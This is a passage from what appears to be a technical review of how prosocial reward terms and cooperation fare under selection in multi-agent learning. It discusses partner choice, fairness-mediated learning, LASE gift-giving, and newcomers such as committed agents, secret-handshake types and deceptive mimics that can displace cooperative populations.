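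Under out-for-tat, an agent that defects always gets a new random partner. If μ is the population's average value of y, this new partner cooperates with probability μ on average. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner with probability y, so it is more likely to keep a cooperative one. Its next partner therefore cooperates with average probability

E(y²) + (1 − μ)μ = μ + V

where V is the variance of y, a measure of how much agents differ. Cooperating in one round thus raises the expected reward from the partner's next action by bV.

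If agents play only two rounds, this benefit can arise once, while cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by c in both rounds. On average, cooperation grows if

bV > 2c

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues state this limit as four times c, but their formula gives eight. If all agents cooperate equally often, V is zero, and defecting does not affect how good the next partner is.

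If pairs always stay together or always split up, the population converges to defection, because an agent's action doesn't affect who its next partner will be. Permanent partners cannot reciprocate in this model, since each agent is equally likely to cooperate with everyone. Over two rounds, a rule that keeps pairs together only when both defect works as well as out-for-tat, because it keeps defectors with one another while cooperators change partners.

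Longer episodes make cooperation easier to sustain, but not for every agent. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and half the population always cooperates while the other half always defects. Under out-for-tat, a four-round episode is long enough to favour more cooperation by an agent that already cooperates nearly every time, because the agent keeps each cooperative partner it finds. No episode is long enough for an agent that nearly always defects. One act of cooperation lowers its reward by 1 and raises its expected reward in the next round by only 0.75, and then the agent defects again and loses its partner.

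Randomness can create the differences between agents that cooperation needs. Agents learn from a few games with random partners, so even identical agents come to behave differently, and faster when each update is larger. Russell and colleagues added this effect to their equations and checked the results against 30 simulations of 1,000 learners over 5 million episodes, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. When every agent started with a 50% chance of cooperating, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of cooperators. In other simulations, V started at 0.05, below the 0.067 that the average condition requires, and cooperators still emerged. In these runs, the population split into agents that nearly always cooperated and agents that nearly always defected.

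A few altruists could also supply the necessary variety. With the same b and c, V would rise above 0.067 once altruists made up about 7% of a population otherwise composed of near-certain defectors. Above that share, altruists would earn more than the defectors, but the selfish learners would also start learning to cooperate.

### Scarce and false information

An agent can follow out-for-tat using only its own experience with its current partner, but it can misjudge that partner after only a few rounds. In *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (2016), agents refuse to play with anyone who has defected in at least half of their games together. Suppose an agent that means to cooperate defects by accident 10% of the time. If it keeps playing, a fifth of its partners will eventually refuse it, half of them after the first game. Because those partners won't play with it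 again, they never find out that it meant to cooperate.

Choosing well among strangers requires information about how they have treated others. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* compares agents that choose partners by visible attributes alone with agents that start the same way but then watch everyone's games and choose only cooperators. In this 2021 model, the agents that use more information earn more. Agents that judge only by appearance may pass over an altruist that resembles known defectors.

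When reputation covers only an agent's last action, a defector can also cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it, as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out. In Anastassacos and colleagues' game, an agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting averages 3.5 per round against unconditional cooperators, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat partners it averages only 2. Altruists that rely on partner choice alone are therefore more vulnerable to this trick than selfish learners that retaliate. A longer record would help, but Dasgupta and Musolesi assumed that their own reputation scores were complete and honest.

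Leaving is less selective in groups, because an agent that leaves a defector also leaves the cooperators. *Cooperation in public goods games* (2017) finds that leaving in response to others' behaviour can still bring cooperators together. Leaving can also shrink a group until each contributor gets back more than it puts in. For example, if each contribution of 1 point becomes 3 points that all members share equally, the contributor gets back 0.6 points in a group of five but 1.5 in a pair. In the paper's model, selection favours cooperation when players stay for several rounds, but starts to work against it when they stay too long.

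### Cooperative behaviour without the reward term

Anastassacos et al. and Russell et al. trained only selfish learners. The cooperation they found suggests that partner choice can sometimes replace a prosocial reward term, but it isn't evidence that such a term survives. If selfish learners cooperate as reliably as altruists, both earn the same, and the share of altruists changes only by chance.

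Selection can remove the prosocial reward term while most behaviour stays cooperative. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and other agents cannot see what happens in one game in ten. Altruists and selfish agents both cooperate in the games that others can see. In the hidden games, altruists still cooperate, but a selfish agent that can tell it is unobserved defects and earns 1 point more. This gives the selfish agent an average advantage of 0.1 points per game. Under the replicator equation, altruists would fall from 99% to 1% of the population in about 92 units of time, ten times as long as with random partners and no reputations.

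Altruists could keep an advantage if partners chose them for their motives as well as their record. A partner earns 0.3 points more per game with an altruist than with a selfish agent that defects when unseen, so a partner able to verify the altruism weight would have a reason to stay with the altruist. If finding a new partner takes one round and relationships normally last ten, the selfish agent would average 1.91 points per round, including its gains from unseen defections, while an altruist whose partner never left would average 2.

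## Can a reward that adjusts to its co-players hold out against selfish learners?

A reward that adjusts to its co-players can survive among selfish learners, at least in repeated two-player games where both agents know each other's payoffs. In simulations of one such rule, selection favoured it over selfish learning even when only one agent in a thousand started with it. The rule succeeds by giving selfish partners a reason to cooperate, so it has little advantage in games where selfish learners already do well. A newer method that rewards co-players for helping has also worked alongside selfish learners, but its tests did not include selection.

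### Switching between two aims

An agent with a large fixed altruism weight keeps giving to a partner that defects, while an agent that only dislikes inequality has no reason to cooperate first. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule that avoids both problems, which they call fairness-mediated team learning. The learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn about the same, and to narrow the gap when they don't.

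In the simulations, two players play a long repeated game, and then one of them may revise its strategy. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The player compares its current strategy with a version in which each probability differs by at most 0.1, and switches if the new version does better by its current objective.

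Let π₁ be the learner's average payoff per round and π₂ its partner's. A selfish learner always tries to increase π₁. A fairness-mediated learner tries to increase one of two other quantities:

efficiency: π₁ + π₂

fairness: −|π₁ − π₂|

At each learning step, it chooses efficiency with probability

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²)

and fairness otherwise. The number σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. For the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, McAvoy and colleagues used σ = 0.1. The learner then always pursues efficiency if payoffs are equal, but does so only 61% of the time if the gap is 0.1, 14% if it is 0.2, and 1% if it is 0.3.

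These objectives guide the choice of a whole strategy, whereas a prosocial reward term applies at every step. But both raise the same question about survival, because the learner's target depends on its partner's payoff, while selection depends only on the learner's own.

### Leading a selfish partner out of mutual defection

Suppose a fairness-mediated learner and a selfish learner both start by always defecting. Both earn 0, so the fairness-mediated learner aims for efficiency. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2, which raises the total, so it starts to cooperate sometimes. This puts its partner ahead, so it switches its aim to fairness and cooperates less often after a defection.

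At this stage, the partner never cooperates, so the learner's responses to cooperation don't affect either player's payoff. Those responses can still change, because each change to the learner's strategy may alter several probabilities at once. The learner can become more likely to cooperate after cooperation, while the fairness objective keeps it from cooperating too often after defection.

The selfish partner starts to benefit from cooperating once the difference between these two responses exceeds c/b, which is one half here. For example, the learner might cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and 20% of the time after it defects. Average payoffs per round are then:

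| Selfish partner's behaviour | Partner earns | Fairness-mediated learner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Always cooperates | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The partner earns more by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate. The fairness-mediated learner then earns more than the partner, and it can narrow the gap by cooperating more. Once both always cooperate, each earns 1, and no change can raise the total or make the payoffs more equal. The partner gains nothing by defecting again as long as the learner would respond by cooperating less than half the time.

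McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 pairs from random starting strategies. About 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When one player was a fairness-mediated learner, more than 99% of pairs reached mutual cooperation. When both players started by always defecting, selfish pairs never stopped defecting, while pairs with one fairness-mediated learner reliably did, even if b was only slightly larger than c.

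Neither efficiency nor fairness was enough by itself. Learners that pursued only efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish partners exploited them in most runs. Learners that pursued only fairness got equal but often low payoffs. Combining fairness with the learner's own payoff, instead of the pair's total, worked about as badly as selfish learning.

### Stag hunts, snowdrift games and failures

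The rule did less well in some other games. The table shows the share of pairs that reached an approximately efficient outcome, where the total payoff is close to the highest possible. R and P are again the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while T goes to a lone defector and S to a lone cooperator.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Two selfish learners | One selfish, one fairness-mediated |
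|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 1, −1, 2, 0 | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, best to take turns | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 5% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, high P | 4, 0, 5, 3 | 3% | 20% |
| Stag hunt | 5, 1, 4, 2 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, lower S and T | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift | 3, 0, 4, −1 | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, best to take turns | 3, 0, 9, −1 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The worst failures occur when neither player can raise the total payoff alone. If both players defect and one switches to cooperation, the total changes from 2P to S + T. In the second stag hunt, it falls from 4 to 3, so even an efficiency-seeking learner won't switch. The same happens in the prisoner's dilemma with a high P. Two fairness-mediated learners can't escape mutual defection in these games either, because each revises its strategy separately. The rule still makes pairs less likely to settle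 on mutual defection in the first place. In the first stag hunt, a lone cooperator raises the total, but a tenth of pairs still failed.

In snowdrift games, two selfish learners often end up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. With T = 4, they earn 0 and 4, although each could have earned 3. A fairness-mediated learner avoids such a large gap, and nearly all pairs that included one reached equal payoffs. With T = 9, the players do best by taking turns defecting, which earns each an average of 4.5. Selfish pairs almost always reached the highest total in that game, but only 22% shared it fairly, compared with over 99% of pairs that included a fairness-mediated learner.

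### When the learning rules themselves compete

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete in a large population with random pairing. Each pair stayed together for n learning steps, and the resulting payoffs went into the replicator equation. When n is small, selection changes how common each rule is about as fast as the players change their strategies, while a large n gives players time to adapt to each other before selection acts.

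In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, selfish learning won when n, the number of steps, was below about 20. For somewhat larger n, either selfish or fairness-mediated learning could win, depending on which was more common at the start. Above about 60 steps, fairness-mediated learning took over regardless of its starting share.

A fairness-mediated learner loses payoff early on, when it cooperates with a partner that still defects. It recovers the loss only after the partner has learned to cooperate. If selection acts too soon, it is based on a payoff that includes the early loss but not the later gain.

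The shares of pairs that reached cooperation imply roughly these long-run payoffs:

| | Meets selfish learner | Meets fairness-mediated learner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 0.06 | 1 |
| Fairness-mediated learner | 1 | 1 |

A rare fairness-mediated learner does far better than the selfish majority because it can get its partner to cooperate, which selfish learners usually can't do. It spreads without assortment, even though McAvoy and colleagues found that selfish learners averaged at least as much as their fairness-mediated partners in every game.

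Once fairness-mediated learners are common, selection against selfish newcomers is much weaker. A selfish newcomer cooperates with the residents and earns about 1, as the residents do with one another. It earns less than they do only when it meets another selfish learner. If 1% of the population is selfish, the residents' advantage is only about 0.009 per round. If following the fairness-mediated rule reduced a learner's payoff by 0.01 per round, perhaps because it had to keep track of both players' earnings, about 1% of the population could remain selfish. This would do little damage, because those selfish learners would mostly cooperate.

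The other prisoner's dilemmas, both stag hunts and the snowdrift game with T = 4 followed the same pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma with a high P, fairness-mediated learning needed about 100 learning steps to win. It had no clear advantage in the snowdrift game where players do best by taking turns, because selfish pairs already earned the highest average payoff. Those pairs often split the payoff unequally, but selection depends only on a rule's average payoff.

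These results cover competition between two rules only, so they don't show that fairness-mediated learning would hold out against every alternative.

### A comparison with people

To see whether people learn selfishly, McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing their opponent was a computer program. Some programs were extortionate, meaning they always earned at least as much as the student. Others were generous and never earned more than the student. Students earned the most money by always cooperating, whichever kind they faced.

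A student who always cooperated with the strongly extortionate program would have earned about €0.19 per round, and the program €0.37. Mutual defection gave each €0.10. A selfish learner should therefore accept the unequal outcome, while a learner that cares about fairness might refuse it.

Students cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds against both the strongly extortionate and the strongly generous program. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one. The financial incentive to cooperate was the same in both cases, so selfish learning doesn't explain the difference. With milder versions of the programs, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. It disappeared when students knew they were playing against a computer.

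The experiment is stronger evidence against purely selfish learning than for this alternative, because a fixed dislike of earning less than one's opponent would also make a student refuse to cooperate with an extortionate program. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since there were only 60 students across four programs.

### Does the learner need to keep the same partner?

Selfish learners may do much better if they change partners between learning steps. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. In fixed pairs, most learned to defect. When each learner got a random partner before every learning step, average payoffs fell at first but eventually rose to the maximum of 3.

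Some reciprocators, learners that reward cooperation and punish defection, survive the early decline. Other learners meet them and discover that cooperating earns more reward. As cooperation spreads, the reciprocators become a little more forgiving, which makes it easier for defectors to start cooperating.

This weakens the case for fairness-mediated learning, since the low payoffs of its selfish rivals depend partly on fixed pairs. If selfish learners in a mixed population end up cooperating anyway, a fairness-mediated learner can't earn more than they do in the long run. Fairness-mediated learning might still help if everyone starts by defecting, because selfish learners can't escape universal defection even when they change partners. Games in which S + T is less than 2P remain a problem for both rules.

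Although agents in this population changed partners, each encounter lasted 10,000 rounds on average, which gave them plenty of time to reward or punish each other. Neither study shows that prosocial learners could succeed against selfish strangers in a donation game played only once.

McAvoy and colleagues also tested fairness-mediated learning without fixed pairs, in a simulation of 100 agents that learned by imitating one another. Both selfish and fairness-mediated imitators earned more as the fairness-mediated type became more common, and a selfish imitator always gained by switching type. The rule can therefore be useful without a fixed partner, though how useful depends on how the selfish agents learn.

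### Selection on sensitivity to payoffs

More recent work suggests that selection can favour a learner that sometimes acts against its immediate interests even if it has no concern for others. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let selection change how strongly learners respond to their own payoffs. A player that could gain d by changing its action does so with probability

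1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

where β is its sensitivity. At β = 0, the player decides at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the better action.

In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity kept increasing, so players defected more and earned less. In many snowdrift games, it settled at a moderate level. For example, if a player gets 0.1 for cooperating while its partner gets 1.5 for defecting, a player with β = 2 has a 45% chance of switching to defection when it revises its action, although this lowers its payoff to 0. A more sensitive partner then has a strong incentive to cooperate, which gives the first player 1.5. In some stag hunts, the population split into high- and low-sensitivity groups.

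A fairness-mediated learner also takes a short-term loss that changes what its partner does. But Couto and colleagues mostly studied players that cooperate or defect without reacting to the previous round. Such players can't make cooperation worthwhile for their partners in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas fairness-mediated learners can, because their strategies depend on the partner's last move.

### Gifts that depend on who helps

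In games such as *Cleanup*, an agent can also influence its co-players by giving them part of its reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, a method that adjusts these gifts separately for each co-player. Like the contracts Willis and colleagues proposed, these gifts transfer reward between agents.

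A LASE agent estimates how much a co-player's latest action helped it, compared with what it expected that co-player to do. If there are N agents, agent i gives agent j a share of its reward equal to

wᵢⱼ = (Q − Q̄) / [(N − 1) · (Qmax − Qmin)]

Q is agent i's estimate of its own future reward given what everyone just did. Q̄ is the average estimate over all the actions j might have taken, weighted by how likely i thought each one was. Qmax and Qmin are the estimates for j's most and least helpful actions. If the result is negative, agent i gives nothing.

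For example, suppose one of four agents expects a future reward of 5 if a co-player cleans the river and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent thought the co-player had a 25% chance of cleaning, Q̄ is 2, and the agent gives the co-player a quarter of its own reward for cleaning. If it thought the chance was 90%, it gives only about 3%. Gifts therefore depend on how surprising the help was as well as how useful it was.

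Kong and colleagues tested a LASE agent in a four-player version of *Cleanup* with three selfish learners. After 30,000 training episodes, one selfish learner had learned to clean in return for gifts, while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. Groups of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. Replacing the LASE agent with one that maximised the group's total reward left the group's earnings about the same, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing itself.

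In another test, the three co-players followed fixed rules: one always cleaned, one always tried to collect apples, and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave the most reward to the cleaner and the least to the apple collector. This is good evidence that it can avoid rewarding free-riders, though the free-rider in this test could not learn to deceive it.

LASE also worked when every agent used it. In an eight-player version of *Cleanup*, the group earned 56.5 in total, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones. Agents shared rewards more equally than those that maximised the group's total, with equality scores of 0.80 and 0.50 in the four-player game. (Selfish learners scored 0.82, but they had almost nothing to share.)

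In a repeated donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, two LASE agents each cooperated about 93% of the time. Kong and colleagues' simplified formulas for this game imply that against a selfish partner, which gives no gifts, a LASE agent would earn more by defecting while giving its partner gifts for cooperating. The gifts would shrink as the partner cooperated more reliably, until it cooperated in five rounds out of six and each gift just covered its cost of 0.2. The LASE agent would then average 0.83 per round and its partner 0. LASE protects itself well here, but giving a partner only the minimum needed to keep it cooperating is not very altruistic.

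Kong and colleagues did not copy agents according to their earnings, so they did not test whether LASE would spread. The *Cleanup* result is promising, but a selfish learner that collects apples while the LASE agent rewards another agent for cleaning could earn more than the LASE agent.

Two older methods are also designed to influence how co-players learn. LOLA accounts for how an agent's behaviour will affect its partner's next learning step. It reached high total rewards in Kong and colleagues' repeated game but requires detailed information about the partner's learning process. LIO learns how much reward to give others but does not subtract that amount from the giver's own reward, which changes the original dilemma.

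### The costs of adjusting

A fairness-mediated learner needs to know how a change in its strategy would affect both players' payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues note that it only has to know whether a change would improve its objective, not by how much. But even this is difficult if the partner's payoffs are private, and a partner that reports its own payoffs has a reason to lie. For example, if b = 2 and c = 1 and the learner always cooperates, a partner that defects half the time earns 1.5 while the learner earns 0. If the partner claims to have earned 0, the learner sees no gap and has no reason to cooperate less.

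Equal payoffs are also a poor measure of fairness if the players benefit differently from cooperation. In a donation game where cooperation benefits one player by 2 and the other by 5, full cooperation gives them 1 and 4, which the basic rule treats as unfair. McAvoy and colleagues modified the rule to compare payoffs after swapping the players' strategies. More than 99% of pairs then reached a fair and efficient outcome. But the learner must know what the game is worth to its partner, which is also the weak point of Mohamed and colleagues' method.

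LASE does not need access to other agents' rewards, but it must observe their actions and predict what they might have done instead. In a two-player coin-collecting game, its estimates of the relationship varied more than three times as much when it had to infer what its partner could see as when it had the partner's real view. Kong and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates over time, which would reduce errors but make the agent slower to detect when a helpful partner becomes selfish.

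A fairness-mediated learner can lose out to a partner that never adapts. In simulations with the strongly extortionate program from the human experiment, selfish learners came to cooperate fully, while fairness-mediated learners did not. Refusing the unequal outcome lowers the learner's payoff and brings no later benefit, because the program can't change its strategy.

Even a small tolerance for inequality lets a partner cheat a little. With σ = 0.1, the learner is about equally likely to pursue efficiency or fairness when their payoffs differ by 0.12. If the learner always cooperates, its partner can create that gap by defecting in 4% of rounds, which gives the partner 1.04 per round and the learner 0.92. A smaller σ would reduce the learner's loss but make it quicker to withdraw when trying to lead a defector towards cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues chose σ for each game by testing 100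 values against a selfish learner, though they report similar patterns with σ = 0.25 in every game.

A partner that understands LASE can earn more by cooperating less reliably. In the donation game with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, the selfish partner earned nothing after learning to cooperate in five-sixths of rounds. If it instead cooperated at random in about 42% of rounds, the LASE agent would give it larger gifts, because each act of cooperation would be more surprising. Both agents would then average 0.21 per round, which is a quarter of what the LASE agent earned before.

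## Which newcomers can displace prosocial agents in an open population?

Prosocial agents that can survive among selfish learners may still lose to other newcomers. Some newcomers ignore the altruism meant to influence them, and others fake the signs that residents use to recognise a cooperative partner. Newcomers that cooperate with everyone can also do damage, because they can replace more careful cooperators and leave the population open to defectors. Researchers have proposed ways to stop most of these newcomers, but they work only if complexity or deception reduces an agent's reward, or if residents can tell who is new.

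### Why the list of rivals matters

An open population is one that agents of new and unvetted types can keep entering. Lengthening the list of rivals that a model allows can completely change which types are stable, as Bester and Güth's effort game shows. With k = 0.5, m = 1, random matching and visible motives, the stable outcomes are:

| Types the model allows | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Any altruism weight | A weight of 1/3, earning 0.469 each |
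| Any weight, or a commitment to one level of effort | A weight of 1/3, or always choosing 2/3 and earning 0.444 |
| Any preferences over outcomes | Nothing that earns less than 0.5 each, the most possible with equal efforts |
| Any preferences, including ones that depend on the partner's type | Almost any equal outcome that earns more than 0.25 each |

DiGiovanni and colleagues added the committed agents. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allowed any preferences over outcomes. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) also allowed preferences that depend on who the partner is. The last two results are for games with a finite number of actions, so they apply to a version of the effort game in which agents choose from a finite list of efforts.

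Every row uses the same game and differs only in the list of possible types. In an open population, that list depends on what outside developers build. An operator can test its agents against the types it knows about, but passing those tests is weak evidence of how the agents would fare against a type that nobody has built yet.

### Agents committed to one action

Visible altruism helps an agent in the effort game because its partner sees it and works harder. This benefit disappears if the partner always makes the same effort. A rare altruist with w = 1/3 can invade a population of selfish agents that respond to it, earning 0.446 to their 0.444. If the residents always choose an effort of 2/3, the altruist earns 0.441 and dies out.

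Committed agents can also spread among altruists. In a population with a weight of 1/3, everyone chooses an effort of 0.75. A newcomer that always chooses 0.75 earns the same as the residents, so it can become common by chance. As it does, a lower weight becomes more profitable:

| | Meets altruist with w = 1/3 | Meets agent committed to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist with w = 1/3 | 0.4688 | 0.4688 |
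| Agent committed to 0.75 | 0.4688 | 0.4688 |
| Altruist with w = 0.2 | 0.4681 | 0.4713 |
| Selfish agent | 0.4649 | 0.4727 |

An agent with a weight of 0.2 can invade once about a fifth of the population is committed to 0.75, and a selfish agent can invade once about half is committed. The committed agents never earn more than the altruists, but they don't lower their effort in response to selfishness, and that punishment had kept selfish agents out.

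DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the general result for a class of two-player games that includes this one. The altruistic weight remains neutrally stable, but so does always playing the selfish equilibrium action, and no type is strictly evolutionarily stable.

The newcomers include committed agents because responding rationally to a partner's motives can leave an agent open to exploitation. In the market game with k = −1, a spiteful firm earned 0.12 because its selfish rival sold less to keep the price up. Against a committed rival that always sells 1/3, the spiteful firm would earn 0.108, less than the 0.111 each firm earns when both are selfish. Commitment can therefore protect an agent from spite, but it also makes the agent unresponsive to altruism.

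### The secret handshake

Some newcomers behave like residents when they meet residents, but recognise one another and cooperate better among themselves. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, compared this to a secret handshake. For example, newcomers that defect against resident defectors but cooperate with each other earn more on average than the residents.

The handshake can bring cooperation to a selfish population, but it can also let newcomers displace any prosocial population that falls short of the best outcome. In the effort game, altruists with a weight of 1/3 earn 0.469 each. Newcomers that choose 0.75 against residents and 1 against each other earn 0.469 from residents and 0.5 among themselves. The conditional cooperators in Salahshour and Couzin's model are even more vulnerable. They average 2.6 with one another because they cooperate only half the time. Newcomers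 that copied this behaviour with residents but always cooperated among themselves would earn 4.5 from each other.

The handshake does not have to be secret. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, residents can see that a newcomer is different, but they care only about outcomes, so they have no reason to treat it differently if it acts just like a resident. However, newcomers have to recognise one another reliably, as Pardo showed.

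These newcomers may have no concern for others. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe one that is indifferent between all outcomes, so it can follow any rule, including a cooperative one. A population could therefore become more cooperative while losing its prosocial reward term.

Robson finds that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, the handshake can raise payoffs only temporarily, because another newcomer can use the same signal and then defect. In a stag hunt the improvement can last, because an agent gains nothing by foraging while its partner hunts.

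### Mimics

Suppose residents in the donation game cooperate only with partners that display a certain sign, and every prosocial agent displays it. Residents earn 2 from each other, while a selfish agent earns 0 from them without the sign and 3 with it. Recognising cooperative partners therefore protects residents only while the sign is hard to fake.

Greenbeard genes have the same weakness, because a gene that produced the sign without the helping would receive help and give nothing back.

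Many models of visible preferences assume that agents cannot fake them. Robson and Samuelson (2011) objected that signals of emotion, and their connection to real emotions, are themselves products of evolution. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) addresses this objection with a model in which preferences and the ability to deceive evolve together.

Each agent in their model has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from its payoff. When two agents at different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if both agents are at the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

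The model allows mutual cooperation to survive if deceiving others costs enough. For each higher level, Heller and Mohlin divide its extra cost by the chance that it deceives an agent at the lowest level. The smallest of these ratios is the effective cost of deception. In games where agents can punish a deviation, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if

gain from deviating < effective cost of deception

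In the donation game, an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 1 point more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Suppose a newcomer loses 0.3 points per encounter because of its sophistication, defects when it deceives a resident, and otherwise cooperates. If it succeeds in 40% of encounters, it earns 2 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 2.1 and invades. If it succeeds in only 20%, it earns 1.9 and fails to invade. The loss comes to 0.75 points per successful deception in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

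Stronger complementarity makes this condition much harder to meet. In the effort game with k = 0.5, if both players make the effort that is best for the pair, either can gain 0.0625 by deviating. With k = 0.9 the gain is 5.06, so deception would have to lower a mimic's payoff by 81 times as much to keep mimics out.

Heller and Mohlin also find that in nearly all games, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable, even when deception takes little effort. This is because agents at the same level can still recognise each other and cooperate, a mechanism known as the secret handshake. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, no population is stable when deception takes little effort, because defectors can invade the cooperators and better cooperators can invade the defectors.

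The main model assumes that equally sophisticated agents see each other's preferences perfectly, which is a strong assumption for software agents from different developers. It also assumes that agents are as good at detecting deception as they are at deceiving. For software, some signs of an agent's preferences are much harder to fake than others. Copying a published reward formula takes almost no effort, so the formula alone would be an unreliable sign.

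### Cooperators that leave a population undefended

Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among conditional ones. In the donation game, visible selfish agents can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than two-thirds of the population.

If checking a partner's type lowers an agent's payoff, selection favours the unconditional cooperators. For example, if the check takes away 0.02 points per encounter, unconditional cooperators would grow from 1% of the population to two-thirds in about 264 units of time under the replicator equation.

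A few defectors can prevent this. A conditional cooperator saves 1 point each time it refuses to cooperate with a selfish partner, so checking partners gains more points than it loses as long as selfish agents make up more than 2% of the population. A population is therefore most at risk after a long period without any defectors. An operator that kept all selfish agents out would also remove the pressure on its own agents to keep checking their partners.

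Herold and Kuzmics describe a subtler version of this drift. A newcomer might treat every type already present exactly as the residents do, but be disposed to sacrifice its own payoff for a type that has not yet arrived. It earns the same as the residents, so it can gradually replace them. When the missing type arrives, everyone sacrifices for it. In the donation game, the new arrival would earn 3 from each of the others, while they would earn 2 from one another.

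The argument applies to any population whose preferences depend only on outcomes, if the game lets one player earn more than the best equal payoff. The donation game meets this condition, but the stag hunt does not. Testing the replacements against the existing population would not reveal the danger, because they behave differently only towards an agent absent from that population.

### Can complexity costs keep newcomers out?

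The computation and learning that complicated behaviour requires may put agents at a disadvantage. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this disadvantage can stop both committed agents and newcomers that use a secret handshake from displacing prosocial agents, but whether it stops committed agents depends on how many different games agents play.

In a single game, a payoff penalty for complexity favours committed agents, which always take the same action, over altruists, which have to work out their best response to each partner. In the effort game, even a tiny penalty lets an agent committed to an effort of 0.75 earn more than the altruists whose effort it matches. Agents committed to slightly less effort then earn more still, and this repeats until everyone always plays the selfish equilibrium action.

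A committed agent may need a different action for each game it plays, while an altruist can use the same weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations that played two versions of the effort game with different values of k. In some runs, agents incurred a penalty of 0.002 for each separate action or weight, and 0.00001 for working out a best response. The total penalty was therefore 0.004 for an agent with a different fixed action for each game and 0.00201 for an altruist.

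Each population had ten agents and evolved for 30 rounds. In each round, agents usually switched to the best response to a randomly chosen member, and occasionally to a random strategy. The cost per action was set close to the lowest value at which populations almost always ended up with a single weight, whether altruistic, selfish or spiteful.

The weight that evolved depended on the mix of games:

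- When half the games had k near zero, the weight took its sign from the k of the other half and was larger when that k was further from zero. If both values were close to zero, agents became selfish or always chose the same action.
- When half the games had k = 0.5 and half had k = −0.5, the weight was positive. When 70% had k = −0.5, it was only 0.0004, which is practically selfish.
- When k was −0.75 in some games and 0.05 in the rest, agents became spiteful even if the harmful games were a small minority.

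With no cost per action, agents usually played the selfish equilibrium in each game. In one set of simulations, a cost of 0.0015 was enough to make every population settle on a weight for others' payoffs. But where 90% of the games had k = −0.5, the weight they settled on led to nearly the lowest total payoff. Complexity costs can thus preserve a weight on others' payoffs, but that weight may be negative, meaning that agents are spiteful.

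The simulations show that this can happen, but not that it is likely. The cost per action was 100 or 200 times the cost of working out a best response. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may seem unrealistically large, but argue that an agent develops a general way of reasoning only once, whereas it has to keep learning separate rules and recognising when each applies.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that a secret handshake, where newcomers behave one way with residents and another way with their own kind, does not let them displace the residents. Such a newcomer needs a more complex rule than an agent that always does the same thing. While it is rare, it almost never meets its own kind, so the extra complexity puts it at a disadvantage without benefiting it. The same disadvantage protects a selfish population from newcomers that would have made it cooperative. They establish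 this for a single game and only conjecture that it holds across several.

The protection is weak if newcomers arrive together. Suppose the handshake lowers a newcomer's payoff by 0.001 per encounter in a donation game population of 100 defectors. Two newcomers meet each other in one of every 99 encounters, which raises each one's average payoff by about 0.02 per encounter, or 20 times the loss from the handshake. A developer that releases many copies of an agent at once could easily overcome this protection.

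Prosocial agents that protect themselves by responding to their partners also lose payoff when complex rules carry a penalty. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) models agents that follow conditional rules and punish defectors. Where these agents coexist with defectors, even a small penalty for following the rules lowers the rule-followers' stable share of the population. If the penalty is large enough, the two groups can no longer coexist stably.

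DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that their results might extend to reinforcement learning, because training often penalises complex behaviour and neural networks seem to favour simple functions. But one developer's training penalty has no effect on agents trained elsewhere. Complexity puts a newcomer at a disadvantage only if it reduces what the newcomer earns in the shared population, for example through slower responses or higher computing bills.

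### Agents that favour their own type

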